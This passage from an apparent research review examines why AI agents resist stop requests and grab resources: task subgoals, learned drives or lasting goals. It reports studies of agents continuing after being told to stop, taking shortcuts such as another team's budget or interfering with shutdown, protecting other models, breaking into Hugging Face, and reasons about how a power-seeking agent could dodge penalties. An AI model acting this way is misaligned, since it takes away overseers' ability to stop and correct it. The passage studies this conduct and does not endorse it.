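One of the six messages, which works much like outcome devaluation, told the agent that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. It was the only message that did not explicitly order the agent to stop, yet it produced the least resistance in all three sets. On SWE-chat, the resistance rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. Evidently the agents often continued for the sake of the task, since they usually stopped when it no longer mattered.

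The models' explanations partly support this. In 12 to 26 per cent of the failures, depending on the set, the explanation was that the task should come first, and in another 5 to 14 per cent it was that the task was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, models also resisted more toward the end of a recording, when there was less left to do. But the most common explanation on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious, and about half the failures on SWE-bench came with no explanation.

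Some of this behaviour may be closer to a reflex. When Biyani and colleagues removed the agents' way of checking a request, the failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from zero to 23 per cent for Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen. In 77 per cent of the failures across all the models, the agent neither stopped nor said it would refuse or delay, and often went on with the task. The agent might have distrusted the message, or the recording might have triggered a routine of issuing one command after another. In these trials, an order from a manager produced less resistance than cancelling the task, so the effect of devaluation depends on the set-up.

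The study tested only goals the agents had received in the recordings, and only how the agents responded once a request arrived. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would have counted as fully compliant. The results are therefore good evidence for temporary subgoals but weak evidence against lasting goals.

### When shortcuts are useful

Models also take resources for a task without permission, though rarely. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget or interfering with a planned shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

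The researchers varied the tasks to find out what led models to take the shortcut. In the standard version, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved method could not complete the task, the number rose to 37. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. In another comparison, where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5 per cent when it did not.

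A learned drive to gather resources or keep running should also have appeared when the shortcut was useless, so these results favour temporary subgoals as the explanation. In most of the cases that the researchers could confirm from transcripts, the models had tried the approved method first. But all the tasks were short, and a weak drive could easily go unnoticed in 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that they recorded the models' behaviour and could not observe their motives.

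The task-based explanation fits some other behaviour less well. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running, which would not obviously help them finish their own work. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human text to protect others, or may have a general aversion to causing harm. Either would be a contextual influence that resembles self-preservation but has a different origin.

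*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies that it classed as evidence of self-preservation, and concluded that they could not distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to the design of the scenarios. Both studies confronted models with an immediate threat. Neither tested whether a model would slowly gather resources or conceal its abilities in case of a later threat, which is where a lasting goal should differ most from a temporary subgoal.

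### Resources for reward and power for later

Mallen distinguishes two motivations that could both pass for resource-seeking. Their targets fall at different points in the chain of causes described in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. One motivation is to gather resources within a task, such as a coding task. This helps the AI earn reward, which leads training to strengthen the motivation. The other is to gain long-term power, which comes at the end of the chain because an AI usually has to earn reward and keep its influence through training before it has much chance of gaining power in the world.

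A motivation to gather resources cannot earn the highest reward alone. An agent that only collected memory and never ran the program would fail its tests, so training would have to combine this motivation with motivations to use the memory, and it could then become one part of a kludge. A motivation to gain long-term power, however, can earn the highest reward by itself, as other scheming motivations can.

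The two motivations also respond differently to correction. Suppose developers notice agents taking too much memory and begin to subtract points for it. An agent motivated to gather memory will take it, lose points and become less inclined to take it next time. An agent that seeks long-term power will see that taking memory would lose it points and will leave the memory alone, so the penalty gives it no reason to change its aim.

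The first agent, which has a learned drive, may still gather more memory than it needs once deployed, mainly in coding tasks. The second, which has a lasting goal, may not seek memory until it finds a way to use it to gain lasting power. An agent that requests memory only when a program needs it has neither, since a temporary subgoal is enough to explain its requests.

### Does the lack of a global goal make an agent safe?

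Agents without a global goal could still pose a serious danger, because a contextual influence can have nearly the same effects as a global goal if its trigger is almost always present. For example, if unfinished work triggers an influence against interruption, that influence will almost always be active in a busy agent. An observer who only saw the agent at work might conclude that it always wanted to keep running.

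A rare trigger can also matter when many copies of an agent are running. If an influence is active in one conversation in a thousand, a system that has a million conversations a day will activate it about a thousand times a day. Most of those activations may be harmless, but if Redwood Research is right that one copy could spread an ambitious goal through shared memory, the goal might need to arise only once.

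Different influences can also support the same step. Suppose an agent can keep access to a server or give it up. An influence toward obeying the rules adds 3 to the score for giving it up. A single influence toward something the server would help with adds 0.8 to the score for keeping it, so the agent keeps it 10 per cent of the time. If five such influences are active at once, together they add 4, and the agent keeps it 73 per cent of the time. The five may have nothing else in common, since one might favour faster tests and another might favour keeping a record of users' preferences.

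The classical argument for convergent drives can also be applied within a single agent. Resources help with many different ends, so influences that favor different actions in most situations may all favor acquiring resources. The effect is weaker if the influences are rarely active together, or if each requires a different resource. Other influences, such as honesty and respect for property, may also combine to push against acquiring resources.

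A kludge can contain lasting motivations even though none of them guides every choice. Sparse motivations, for example, seldom affect behaviour but still give the agent a reason to prepare for chances to act on them. Mallen thinks some kludges would favour taking over the world if an opportunity arose, while others would lead an agent to behave much as it did in training. Whether an agent has a kludge or a single goal therefore does not determine how dangerous it is.

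An agent can scheme toward different goals in different contexts, as Claude 3 Opus may have done. Mallen warns against assuming that an AI that schemes has the same long-term goal in every context.

Aims limited to one task can also lead to serious harm. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. If so, the attack did not require a desire for survival or lasting power.

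The lack of a lasting goal is more reassuring about plans that take months and span many unrelated tasks. Such a plan needs something to sustain it, and an agent whose subgoals end with each task would tend to drop it unless the agent's notes or other copies of the agent revived the plan. The agent would also be worse at keeping secrets. If the coding agent had delayed its shutdown to finish the billing program, an operator could ask about the delay later, while the agent was assigning rooms. Unless the question revived the old influence, the agent might have no reason to hide what it did.

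The routes also need different remedies. The Google DeepMind experiments suggest that clear instructions to put stopping before finishing can outweigh a temporary subgoal, although the commenter doubted that developers could write such an instruction for every harmful step that might help with a task. To prevent a learned drive, developers would have to make sure training doesn't reward agents for gathering resources or persisting when they should stop. Neither remedy is reliable against a lasting goal, because the agent can comply for as long as doing so serves that goal. Researchers have proposed changing how agents value shutdown itself, but Thorstad argues that existing methods of this kind make agents considerably less useful. If the resistance developers had seen came only from unfinished work, they would lose much of an agent's usefulness to fix a narrower problem.
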